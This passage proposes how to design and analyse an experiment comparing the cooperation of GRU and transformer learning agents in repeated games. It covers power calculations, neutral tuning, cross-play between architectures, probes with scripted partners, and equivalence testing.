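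Crossing the factors uses the runs efficiently. Each architecture would have 80 runs, so with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each combination, an average difference of about 0.06 between architectures would stand out. The design would also show whether the effect of partners depends on the architecture. If the GRU agents cooperated only in the mixed pool, while the transformers cooperated in both pools, the claim that learners need varied partners to cooperate would hold only for the GRU agents. A difference between architectures in the effect of partners is harder to detect, and would have to be about 0.13 to stand out.

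Both architectures should receive the same history, the same number of tuning trials and similar amounts of training. To choose settings, researchers could measure how well an agent learns the best reply to a varied set of fixed strategies used nowhere else in the experiment. They should not choose settings by how much the agents cooperate, or by a test that rewards defection, because those criteria are less neutral. Repeating the main comparison at two or three network sizes would show whether the result depends on size.

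After training, the agents should play with partners from other runs, some with the same architecture and some with the other. Cross-play within an architecture is the baseline. If a GRU agent does as well with an unfamiliar transformer as with an unfamiliar GRU agent, the difference in architecture has not made coordination harder. The two types should also train together in some runs, because Lee's mixed markets suggest that results from uniform groups do not reliably predict results from mixed ones. If both types cooperate with agents of the same architecture but one consistently earns more when the two are paired, their dispositions differ.

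To compare strategies, researchers could freeze the agent's weights and pair it with a scripted partner that cooperates for 20 rounds, defects once and then cooperates again. The number of rounds before the agent returns to cooperation would distinguish strategies that look identical in ordinary play. Pairing the agent with a partner that always cooperates would show whether it exploits that partner. Fingerprints could summarize behaviour across many such partners, but researchers would need a separate check for the grim strategy, because fingerprints can fail to distinguish it from always defect.

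Finally, to claim that two architectures cooperate equally, researchers should decide beforehand how small a gap they would regard as unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. The absence of a significant difference is not enough, since a study with very few seeds would rarely find one. For a margin of 0.1 either way and a standard deviation of 0.2, this test takes about 32 seeds per architecture even if the observed gap is zero.
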